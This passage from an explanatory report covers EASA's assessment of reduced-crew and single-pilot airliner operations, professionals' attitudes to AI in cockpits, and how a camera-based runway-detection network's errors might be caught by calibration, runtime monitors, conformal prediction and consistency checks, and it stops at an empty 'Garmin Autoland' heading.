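EASA commissioned a study that tested some of these claims. Airbus and Dassault had approached the agency in 2017 about flying airliners with fewer pilots, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. The study, carried out by research organisations led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, examined two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots are on board, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing.

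*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) or single-pilot operations (SiPO) could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout, and answers the question for eMCO. Its conclusions are not EASA's official position. They draw on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The report mainly compares eMCO with "controlled rest", a practice airlines already use, in which one pilot rests for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under eMCO, a pilot would be absent for two hours or more.

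Rutten and colleagues first considered what would happen if the pilot at the controls fell ill or lost consciousness. In a simulator experiment published in 1971, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues took this as the standard for a monitoring system to match, and found no equipment that could. Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses and poor light may interfere, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, though many cargo flights have no flight attendants. If the pilot were equally likely to fall ill at any moment, the attendant would discover the problem after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as pilots took in the experiment.

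Fatigue makes this more likely to matter. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The resting pilot can't help immediately either. Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask before becoming unable to act usefully. In less urgent emergencies, the proposed procedure keeps the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period. Most participants found this hard to follow, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and wait.

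In one result that favoured the manufacturers, crews dealt with an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part, so this is weak evidence that the concept is safe.

The clearest example of cross-checking came from a simulated medical emergency. A pilot flying alone made an error choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A single case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a pilot working alone can miss an error that two pilots catch together.

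Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is different from showing that eMCO is less safe. The manufacturers had not given them details of their planned monitoring and support systems, so the researchers couldn't judge whether those systems would work.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, considered several replacements for the second pilot, including more automation, an operator on the ground and another member of staff trained to take over. A ground operator needs a secure and reliable radio link, and a trained flight attendant needs regular practice. The researchers concluded that whichever replacement an airline chose, the aeroplane would in practice have to be able to fly itself, because its only pilot might collapse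 during take-off or landing.

US accident records from the 1980s show how much a second pilot can matter. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 pilots became incapacitated, leading to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

A pilot's sudden collapse may be the easier half of the problem. The eMCO report puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, and every failed takeover by the automation is catastrophic, the automation can fail in at most one takeover in 1,000 and still meet the one-in-a-billion target. Engineers could demonstrate that with about 3,000 representative trials without a failure, which is a lot of testing but far less than 3 billion flight hours.

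Subtle incapacitation is much more common than sudden collapse and harder to detect. The affected pilot is still at the controls and may be making bad decisions. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. This figure relies on memory, seems to include severe tiredness, and leaves out cases the pilots didn't notice. Even so, it is about 2,000 times the rate assumed for sudden collapse.

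### What the regulators did next

EASA originally planned to write rules for eMCO first and SiPO later. In January 2025, before the study ended, it moved its target for reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Mexico Business News, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In June it accepted that equivalent safety could not be shown with current cockpits (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

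EASA has since directed its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology for flights that still have two pilots, including systems that reduce workload or monitor a pilot's alertness. The change suits both sides for now, because manufacturers can develop the equipment and build a record with it while the second pilot remains. According to FLYER, the ECA regards single-pilot airliners as stalled only "for the time being". EASA expects to publish a fully revised European safety plan in late 2026.

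On 29 September 2026, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for a crew of two, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026). The exemption was 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

### What aviation professionals would accept

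EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals about AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 respondents who had some connection with AI and chose to take part. About 80% worked in technical areas of the industry and 17% for national authorities. They were not a sample of airline pilots, though some questions asked them to imagine being one.

The survey described eight hypothetical uses of AI, including monitoring a pilot's heart and brain activity, inspecting an aircraft's structure, assigning crews to flights and replacing an air traffic controller. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the neutral point of 4.

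Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one use, which the survey's summary gives as "two thirds". Each person had eight chances to object, which can make opposition look stronger than it is. If a third of respondents had rejected each use, independently of the others, 96% would have rejected at least one. The actual figure of 74% is lower, which suggests that many of the rejections came from the same people.

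In one scenario, which is close to the runway finder, an AI system estimates during the approach whether the landing is likely to fail. If the risk reaches a threshold, the system sounds a warning and starts a go-around automatically, though the pilots can override it. Of the 188 people who answered the question about acceptance, 50% would accept this, 34% would not and the rest had no opinion. The pilots' associations oppose AI that acts first, as this system does.

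The most common reasons for objecting were a desire for better human oversight and concern about who would take the blame. One objector pointed out that a pilot may sensibly continue an approach after exceeding a limit if there is enough margin to correct the deviation, and that an automatic system would cause more go-arounds.

Respondents also considered who should be responsible when a person works with an AI system. Only 13% chose the user as primarily responsible, compared with 34% who chose the organisation that deploys the system. These answers do not fit well with rules that give the pilot in command both final authority and ultimate responsibility.

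### The developers' case

Airbus and Dassault want to reduce airline crews, and companies such as Wisk and Reliable Robotics want to replace the onboard pilot with a supervisor on the ground. Their best argument is that automation doesn't get tired or distracted, so it could prevent some of the accidents that involve crew error. Investigations often find such error among the causes of accidents. Pilots misread instruments, lose track of their position and continue approaches they should abandon.

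In October 2026 the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, published a survey in which 76.8% of 7,200 European pilots reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but even half that share would be alarming. The ECA uses the result to call for better fatigue management. The result also supports keeping a second pilot, though it gives equally good reason to doubt that people are reliable monitors.

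Developers can add that a person who is rarely needed makes a poor backup. As automation takes over more of the flying, pilots practise less and pay less attention, and then have to deal with the hardest situations at short notice. The single-pilot study by Rutten and colleagues strengthens this argument, though it was not meant to. They think that if the aeroplane can fly itself, the remaining pilot's value lies in making decisions when something unforeseen happens, but they also expect that pilot to be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

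Supporters of smaller crews also point out that automation has already replaced the flight engineer, navigator and radio operator, three of the five crew members an airliner might have carried in the 1950s. The pilots reply that those cuts still left two people to check each other, and that the next cut would end this check.

The developers' case is strongest for small aircraft. European rules already allow one pilot to fly some small turboprops commercially, partly because fewer people would die in an accident. Automation would not replace a second pilot on these flights, and it may save everyone on board by landing the aeroplane if the only pilot collapses. A developer would have to match the safety of one pilot, which is much easier than matching that of an airline crew.

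Both sides have money at stake. Manufacturers would have a new product to sell, and airlines could save on pay and training, which is why pilots' groups called the idea a "profit-driven push" (Claims Journal, 2023). However, Rutten and colleagues expected little saving from eMCO unless authorities also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Pilots want to keep their jobs, and ECA and IFALPA also want companies to compensate pilots collectively when flight data they generated helps to build AI systems. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

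### Counting the accidents that didn't happen

Accident reports cover the flights that crews failed to save, but nobody keeps a comparable record of flights that would have crashed if the crew had not intervened. Accidents attributed to crew error therefore can't show, on their own, whether removing pilots would make flying safer.

Suppose that in 10 million flights, crews cause three accidents and rescue 50 aircraft from failures that no designer foresaw. Removing the crews would prevent the three accidents, but the automation would have to handle at least 47 of the 50 failures to keep flying as safe. If crews rescue only four aircraft, the automation would have to handle just one of those failures. The dispute therefore depends on how many aircraft crews rescue, which nobody knows.

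It is hard to see how anyone could count the accidents that pilots have prevented. When a crew deals with a strange fault, investigators can't rerun the flight without the crew to find out whether the aeroplane would have landed safely anyway. Engineers could recreate the fault in a simulator and see whether the automation could handle it, but they would then know about the fault and could design for it. Pilots can reasonably say that the next fault will be different, and developers can reasonably say that pilots are claiming credit for something nobody can examine.

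The normal safety assessment doesn't resolve this, because it credits a crew only with verified responses to particular problems. It leaves out the crew's ability to rescue an aeroplane from an unforeseen failure, so it doesn't register the loss of that ability when the crew is removed.

A requirement for equivalent safety is meant to protect that uncounted benefit, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the crew. Developers can fairly object that nobody has measured the benefit they must match. Second pilots recovered the aircraft in all 51 airline cases, but with 95% confidence that shows only that they fail less than about 6% of the time. Pilots' associations want AI to meet the same standard as any other critical system, although second pilots have never had to prove that they meet it.

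Still, it seems right that manufacturers should bear the burden of proof for airliners. Two-pilot crews have decades of service, and manufacturers can't expect credit for safety systems they haven't described to assessors. In return, EASA could make the standard specific enough to meet. For instance, it could state how quickly a monitor must detect that a pilot is drowsy, and base the figure on newer evidence than a 1971 simulator experiment.

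## Whether a model can reliably signal its own uncertainty

A pilot flying in cloud can't see that the runway finder is wrong, so the warning has to come from the equipment. A monitor with separate sensors can catch large errors. Developers would also like the network itself to give a warning, since it already processes every image and attaches a confidence score to each runway it reports.

An authority could ask for three kinds of warning, which are easy to mix up:

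- Conditions have left the ODD. For example, the aeroplane is 4 km from the runway and the declared limit is 3 km.
- The image is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training images. The flight may still be within the ODD, as when fresh tar lines cross an otherwise ordinary runway.
- The answer may be well off although the image is ordinary. A runway 3 km away covers so few pixels that the reported distance could easily be wrong by 100 m, and an honest error estimate would show that.

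A system can give one of these warnings well and another badly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. Likewise, an aeroplane 3.1 km from the runway in perfect light is outside the operational design domain (ODD) but probably in no danger.

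### Checking the ODD in flight

Ordinary software can check many ODD limits with simple rules that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Satellite navigation and a runway map give the aeroplane's distance and angle from the runway. The date, time and position give the height of the sun.

Weather and runway surface are the conditions most likely to mislead a camera and the hardest for an ODD monitor to check. An airport's weather report may be half an hour old, and airliners don't carry a sensor that measures whether a runway 3 km ahead is wet. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, the ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the data didn't record the weather, so the monitor checked only whether the aeroplane was inside a permitted approach cone.

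### Noise and missing knowledge

A network's output can be uncertain for two reasons. Haze, distance and camera noise blur the runway's edges, so even a perfect network could place them only approximately. The training images may also never have included anything like the scene ahead. More training can reduce only this second kind of uncertainty.

Engineers can train a network to estimate the noise. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built one that locates the four corners of a runway and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. During training, such a network receives a penalty that depends on both its actual error *e* and its stated standard deviation *σ*. For one coordinate, the usual form is

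*e*² ÷ (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*.

If the error is 4 pixels, the penalty is 8.0 for a predicted *σ* of 1 pixel, 2.4 for 10 pixels and 1.9 for 4 pixels. The penalty is lowest when *σ* matches the error, so over many images the network learns to predict large uncertainties where its errors tend to be large.

The network can learn when to state high uncertainty only from its training images. If none of them included fresh tar lines, no penalty raised its stated uncertainty about such lines. Valentin and colleagues therefore warn that their network may be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

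### Confidence scores and calibration

The simplest warning uses the score that an object detector gives each box it draws around a possible object. This score is the estimated probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the estimated probability that the object is a runway. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that such scores often overstate or understate the real uncertainty.

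Engineers can measure the mismatch. They sort test images into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. If band *b* contains *n*ᵦ of the *N* images, with average confidence *c*ᵦ and accuracy *a*ᵦ, the expected calibration error is

Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|.

The table works through an invented test of 1,000 images.

| Stated confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of images |
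|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 1.2 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 2.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 3.8 points |

If the finder warned whenever its confidence was below 90%, it would give no warning for 35 of its 132 errors (27%) and would wrongly flag 203 of its 868 correct answers.

Engineers could remove the whole calibration error by relabelling the bands as 55%, 74% and 95%, but the warning would still miss the same 35 errors. Calibration matches confidence to accuracy across a group of answers without showing which of them are wrong. A network that assigned 86.8% confidence to every image in this test would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless as a warning because it would be the same for right and wrong answers.

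A calibration figure for the whole test, like an average error rate, can hide poor results in one condition, such as wet runways in low sun.

A position estimate's uncertainty is calibrated if the true position lies within one stated standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. Valentin and colleagues tested this on LARD, the dataset used in most of the recent experiments. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) published the dataset in *LARD* to address a lack of open aerial images. It consists mostly of synthetic views of runways, with some hand-labelled frames from real landings.

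Valentin and colleagues' networks located the corners with an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels in small crops of the original images. The version they examined in detail typically predicted an uncertainty of about one pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and they suggested widening its predicted uncertainties by about 20% for safety-critical use.

If a model's errors follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation is 20% larger than the model estimates, the range that should hold 95% of them holds 90%. That difference is small, but a safety case depends on the extreme errors, where the effect is much larger. A range that should be exceeded five times in a million would be exceeded about 140 times, nearly 30 times as often as it should be.

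The result may also overstate performance, because Valentin and colleagues split their images between training and validation at random, whereas Dario and colleagues split theirs by runway.

### Looking for what the network doesn't know

Ensembles address missing knowledge more directly. Engineers train perhaps five networks on the same images from different random starting values. The networks tend to disagree where the training images don't determine the answer, so a wide spread of answers serves as a warning.

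The method needs a lot of computing. Valentin and colleagues' networks process 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, so five running in turn would process only 6 to 12. More seriously, all five networks can agree on a wrong answer. If every dark, sharp-edged strip in the training images was a runway, all five may misidentify the newly surfaced taxiway as a runway.

Zouzou and colleagues compared two detectors on the same images and found no clear relationship between how accurately one drew its box around the runway and how accurately the other did. This is mildly encouraging, but both detectors were very accurate, so most of the differences were small, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether they would make large errors together.

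An out-of-distribution detector looks for unfamiliar images instead. Dario and colleagues' version measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. This should work for a camera fault or thick fog. It is unlikely to flag the taxiway, whose colours and edges are ordinary but in the wrong place.

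Other monitors examine the network's internal values while it processes the image. Dario and colleagues recorded these values when the network found runways correctly in training, drew boundaries around them, and rejected later results whose values fell outside. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, in which engineers identify the internal features that the network relies on and discard any result produced without them. This is meant to catch confident answers that lack those features even though the image looks normal. It would still accept a taxiway that activated the features of a runway.

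### How many errors the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues measured how well such monitors work. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic LARD images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this standard, the detector was wrong on about 20% of the test images.

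The paper gives its results as shares of all images. The table converts them into the two quantities that matter for the runway finder.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach cone (ODD) | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties (out of distribution) | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would reject 20% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers. The first two monitors did hardly better than that. This is not a fair test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the declared limits even when the network would have answered correctly. The monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance.

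The team then degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. In heavy fog, the image-property monitor caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct answers. Even with light noise, it caught every error by rejecting almost every image. The most worrying case was a medium level of blur resembling frosted glass, where the detector was wrong on 39% of images and the image-property monitor missed 85% of the errors. Adding the monitor of internal values reduced the share of missed errors to 71%.

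Together, the three monitors missed 52% of errors on the original test images. The running example allows only one in 10,000 errors to go undetected, so the measured rate is about 5,200 times that limit.

Some of that gap comes from the experiment. The detector was small, the monitors were deliberately simple, and many of the "errors" were boxes that fitted the runway loosely and might not have endangered anyone. Dario and colleagues also judged each image alone, whereas the runway finder processes 20 a second. Successive frames are not independent, as with the taxiing guard. If the monitors did miss errors independently from one frame to the next, an error would have less than one chance in 10,000 of escaping 15 frames in a row. False alarms would also add up over those frames, and Dario and colleagues already consider the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

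### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, which makes it attractive for certification. It replaces a single answer with a range and works with any trained network. To apply it to the finder's distance estimate, engineers would take four steps:

1. They set aside *n* calibration images that the network did not train on.
2. They measure the size of the network's error on each image and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
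3. They choose an acceptable risk *α* and find the error in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. They report every later distance as the network's estimate plus or minus *q*.

With 999 calibration images and a risk of 10%, *q* is the 900th smallest error. If that is 80 m, a reported distance of 1,500 m becomes a range from 1,420 to 1,580 m. The guarantee is

P(truth in set) ≥ 1 − *α*,

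where the set is here the range of distances. The proof is a matter of counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has at least 900 chances in 1,000 of being no larger than *q*. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the network doesn't even have to be good. A poor network simply gets a wide range.

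Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the box that a detector draws around the runway. Later processing crops the image to this box, so a box that cuts off the runway's corners can ruin the position estimate. Two detectors scored about 97% and 98% on the usual measure of accuracy, yet very few of their boxes contained the whole runway. The team enlarged the boxes, dividing the permitted risk of missing part of the runway equally among the four sides. With that risk set at 30%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of images, above the 70% target. Each side moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average.

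Conformal prediction therefore works as promised on LARD, but the demonstration uses a 30% risk, which is far too high for aviation. The example allows unannounced wrong guidance on only one approach in 10 million. To meet that limit by conformal prediction alone, engineers would need about 10 million calibration approaches. With fewer, step 3 requires an error beyond the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide range keeps the guarantee.

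The guarantee also holds only on average over approaches like those in the calibration set. If 980 of 1,000 approaches are in clear air and 20 are in fog, the range could contain the true distance on 897 of the clear approaches and 4 of the foggy ones. That total of 901 meets the 90% guarantee, even though a pilot in fog would get a correct range only one time in five.

The method guarantees P(truth in set) on average across all approaches, but not P(truth in set, given fog). Engineers can calibrate separately on foggy approaches to get a guarantee for fog as a whole, provided they have enough of those approaches and the aeroplane can detect fog. That guarantee is still an average, and thin morning mist and dense sea fog may produce very different errors. Dividing the conditions further never produces a guarantee for the particular approach a pilot is flying. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge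 that even the average guarantee no longer applies if the fog is unlike anything in the calibration set.

### A consistency check from satellite navigation

A satellite receiver can detect a faulty signal when it has more measurements than it needs to calculate its position. A picture of a runway can allow a similar check if the aircraft's computer knows the runway's dimensions. The four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six needed to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation.

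Valentin and colleagues use the two spare measurements to decide whether to reject an image. The network predicts where the corners are and how uncertain each prediction is. Ordinary software finds the position and orientation that best fit these predictions, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. If the predicted and calculated corners differ by much more than the stated uncertainties allow, the system rejects the image, without needing a pilot or external sensor to supply the right answer.

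The researchers tested the check on a common mistake, in which the network places the far end of the runway much too close. They shifted the far end by 184 m in every validation image, and the mismatch scores were clearly separate from those of the unaltered images. This is a good result for an important kind of error, but they tested only that kind, at one size, and reported no miss rate.

The check can also miss errors that are consistent across all the corners, as the paper describes, because the software can find a position that fits them perfectly. If an airport has two parallel runways of the same size and the network locks on to the wrong one, every corner matches and the check accepts guidance towards a runway that may have another aircraft on it. The ODD used by Dario and colleagues avoids some such cases by requiring that the aeroplane be within the approach cone of only one runway,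 but something other than the network has to verify that.

In a later paper, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, the same research group (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a protection level, a bound on the position error that should hold with a stated probability even if one corner is wrong and the check misses it. If the bound exceeds the limit for the landing approach, the system signals that it is unavailable. Satellite landing systems already work this way.

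Their simulation used a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. From 2 km away, the bound on the aeroplane's distance along the approach exceeded 700 m. The bounds on its sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 m, while the runway's edge is only 25 m from its centreline. A finder with bounds this wide would be unavailable for much of the approach.

The bounds shrink if another instrument supplies the aeroplane's orientation and the calculation treats it as exact. At 2 km, they fell to less than 140 m along the approach, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height. The bounds also shrink with more reference points. At 1 km, with the orientation unknown, using 30 points instead of four corners cut the bound along the approach from over 400 m to less than 26 m. These figures suggest that the idea could become practical, though the network would have to locate many more features reliably.

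The weakest part of the calculation is its input. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is badly wrong on one image in 10,000, independently of the others, because nobody has measured the real rate. They allow a total risk of one in 100,000 and give half of it to missed faults. With four corners, a fault then occurs on about four images in 10,000, and the check may miss

(0.5 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.25%

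of them, which is 125 times the share allowed in the running example.

The four-corner check can't guarantee a bound when two corners are wrong at once. If the real fault rate were above about one in 800 per corner, the chance of this happening would use up the entire risk allowance. The two faults are also unlikely to be independent, since placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close moves two corners together. Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring the fault rate and testing the method on real runway images to later work.

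### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Every one of these warnings has a threshold, and moving it trades false alarms against missed faults. The consistency check is a good example because its behaviour follows from a formula. Suppose normal errors are about one pixel, and a fault leaves a total mismatch of six pixels after the software finds the best fit.

| Good images rejected | Faults of this size missed |
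|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 18 | 1 in 10,000 |

The check can therefore meet the one-in-10,000 requirement for this fault, but only by rejecting one in 18 good images. At that threshold, it would still miss a fault with half the mismatch about one time in five. Widening the stated uncertainties by 20% also makes the check less sensitive, because a six-pixel mismatch then counts as only five pixels.

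Developers can improve the results across the whole table only by making the network more accurate or giving the check more measurements. Adding a second kind of warning helps if it catches different errors, but Dario and colleagues found that each kind adds its own false alarms. The software can also wait for several frames before giving a warning, which filters out brief false alarms but delays genuine warnings.

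No published result here comes close to showing that a camera-based network can detect its own errors while missing only one in 10,000. The evidence better supports a modest role for these methods. The autopilot can use a calibrated error estimate to weight each measurement, and a consistency check can remove some gross errors before the separate sensors are needed to detect them.

### What EASA asks for

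The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper asks applicants to design the system to indicate how much confidence to place in its output, based on measurement or on an estimate of the uncertainty. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), its outputs are within the specified performance limits, and its confidence is at the level specified for operation. The aircraft should record the results of this monitoring.

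EASA wants ODD monitoring to cover both the range and the distribution of the inputs. The aeroplane can check the range at once by comparing its distance from the runway with the 3 km limit. A change in distribution may become visible only over many flights, for example if an airline starts using the finder mostly near that limit.

None of these objectives sets an acceptable miss rate, false-alarm rate or calibration error. A finder could satisfy their wording by displaying the raw confidence score, although an authority would presumably ask how reliable the score was.

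EASA treats information for the crew separately, under operational explainability. It proposes to judge an explanation by whether it is understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. These requirements start at Level 1B, where the AI helps a person choose between options. At Level 1A, where the AI only adds to what a person can perceive, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient. If an authority classified a finder that only displays guidance as Level 1A, the pilot might receive less explanation of an error than the hazard seems to warrant.

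### A test on withheld approaches

An authority could turn EASA's objectives into a pass-or-fail test by using landing approaches that the applicant has never seen. The authority would choose the airports, times of day and weather for filming only after the applicant had frozen the network and its warning thresholds. Some approaches should go slightly outside the ODD to test whether the system detects this. LARD is unsuitable for the test because anyone can download it and train on it. A private set of images wouldn't work well either, since each manufacturer's camera has its own lens and position on the aircraft.

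The applicant would state in advance the maximum miss rate and false-alarm rate it claims, counting each approach once regardless of how many frames it contains. The authority would then compare these claims with the results and their confidence intervals. The invented results below show why the authority should also ask for the rates for each condition.

| Condition | Approaches with wrong guidance | Warnings missed | Miss rate, with 95% confidence interval |
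|---|---|---|---|
| High sun, dry runway | 200 | 0 | 0% (0 to 1.8%) |
| Haze | 150 | 0 | 0% (0 to 2.4%) |
| Low sun, wet runway | 50 | 4 | 8% (2 to 19%) |
| All | 400 | 4 | 1% (0.3 to 2.5%) |

An applicant who claimed a miss rate of 3% would meet that claim overall but not on wet runways in low sun. False alarms need to be analysed the same way. If the system wrongly rejected 12 of 3,000 good approaches, the false alarm rate would be 0.4%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 0.7%.

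As with any monitor, it is difficult to find enough errors to test it on. A finder that is wrong once in 1,000 approaches would need 400,000 approaches to produce 400 errors, so the authority would have to provoke most of them by choosing hard conditions or adding glare, blur and dirt to real footage. Even then, the test could support a miss rate of about 1%, not one in 10,000, so separate sensors would have to provide the rest of the protection.

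The authority can also use each set of approaches only once. If an applicant fails, studies the failures and adjusts the threshold, the same approaches no longer test how the system handles something new. Applicants who could retake the same test would eventually pass it, so a second attempt needs a fresh set, even though that is expensive.

The applicant should prove that the warning comes early enough. Suppose a go-around has to begin at least 30 m above the ground, and the guidance goes wrong at 45 m. An aeroplane flying at 70 m/s on a three-degree path descends about 3.7 m each second. If the software waits three seconds to confirm the problem before warning the pilot, and the pilot takes two more to respond, the go-around begins at about 27 m. If the software waits only half a second, the go-around begins at about 36 m, but the shorter wait will cause more false alarms. The authority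 should therefore measure the rates of missed warnings and false alarms with the delay that the aircraft will use in service, and count any warning that comes too late as a miss.

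## What counts as failing safely when an aircraft cannot stop

A taxiing aircraft can brake when its camera fails, but one in flight has to keep moving, so every safe response is another manoeuvre that needs fuel, time and working equipment. The right response depends on the phase of flight.

| Situation | Usual safe response | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Stop | Brakes |
| Take-off | Stop if still slow enough; otherwise continue and climb | Enough runway, or enough thrust |
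| Cruise | Hold, or divert to another airport | Fuel, navigation and acceptable weather at the other end |
| Uncontrolled fire | Land at once | The nearest runway, or a field |
| Approach | Go around | Thrust, height and a clear path ahead |
| Last seconds before touchdown | Finish the landing, or go around and perhaps touch the runway briefly | A view of the runway, or guidance that still works |
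| Small drone, any phase | Land or end the flight | Ground with nobody on it |

After a go-around, the crew still have to land somewhere, and whatever made the runway finder fail may still be there. If the cause was low sun on a wet runway and the aeroplane comes back 15 minutes later, the sun will have moved less than four degrees. The crew need a different landing aid, or enough fuel to reach an airport that has one.

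### Automatic landings in fog

Airliners have been able to land automatically in poor visibility since the 1960s. They usually follow radio beams from the ground and raise the nose for touchdown at a height measured by a radio altimeter. These systems use conventional software.

A fail-passive landing system disconnects after a fault and leaves the aeroplane in trim and on its path, so the pilot can take over. A fail-operational system completes the landing with the equipment that still works.

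The difference comes from redundancy. When two channels calculate the same steering command, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the system can only disconnect. With three channels, it can ignore the one that disagrees and keep operating. Two self-checking pairs achieve the same result because the faulty pair shuts down and the other continues.

The decision height is the height at which pilots must either see enough of the runway or its lights to land, or go around. For a fail-passive system it is typically no lower than 50 feet, because a pilot may have to finish the landing by hand. A fail-operational system may need no decision height, but it has an alert height, often 100 or 200 feet. If a fault above that height disables the spare equipment, the crew don't continue the landing as a fail-operational one. If the fault happens below it, the system continues the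 landing, because a second fault in the few remaining seconds is very unlikely.

That reasoning works for parts that fail at random, but not for a neural network. Running the same network on three computers protects against a broken processor. But if the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, all three computers give the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper warns applicants about this kind of duplication and suggests checking that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

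### Losing the runway finder at 1,000 feet and at 50 feet

The example ODD runs from 3 km to 300 m before the runway, or from about 570 feet down to 100 feet on a normal three-degree path. The finder therefore can't land the aeroplane within its declared ODD. Suppose the developer wants to extend the ODD so that the finder guides the autopilot from 1,000 feet to touchdown.

At 1,000 feet and 70 m/s, the aeroplane is about 5.5 km from the runway and 83 seconds from the ground. A fail-passive design is good enough at this point because, if the guidance disappears, the autopilot can hold the aeroplane steady while the crew go around or select another aid.

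At 50 feet, the aeroplane would reach the ground in about four seconds at the same rate of descent. If the pilots can see the runway, they can land by hand or go around, so a fail-passive design may still be acceptable. If they can't see it, losing guidance would be at least hazardous, because they would have to go around from just above the ground, possibly while drifting off the runway.

In the earlier examples, the finder withdrew its guidance on one approach in 1,000. If those losses were spread evenly over the 83 seconds, about 5% would happen in the last 50 feet, or one approach in 20,000. Counting one approach as one flight hour, that is 500 times the rate allowed for a hazardous failure condition. Adding a second, independent source of guidance with the same failure rate would bring the rate of losing both well below the limit. But if 1% of the losses had a cause that disabled both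 sources, the pair would still fail at five times the allowed rate.

The second source could be inertial sensors rather than another AI. If they drift at one nautical mile per hour, their position error grows by about half a metre each second. If they take over at 50 feet and the aircraft touches down seven seconds later, they add less than 4 m of sideways error, and the radio altimeter can still time the flare. After another 30 seconds of rolling along the runway, the error would be about 19 m, and the edge of a 45 m wide runway is only 22.5 m from the centreline. So this fallback could guide the touchdown but not the whole landing roll. It also works only if the finder was right just before it failed.

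### Garmin Autoland

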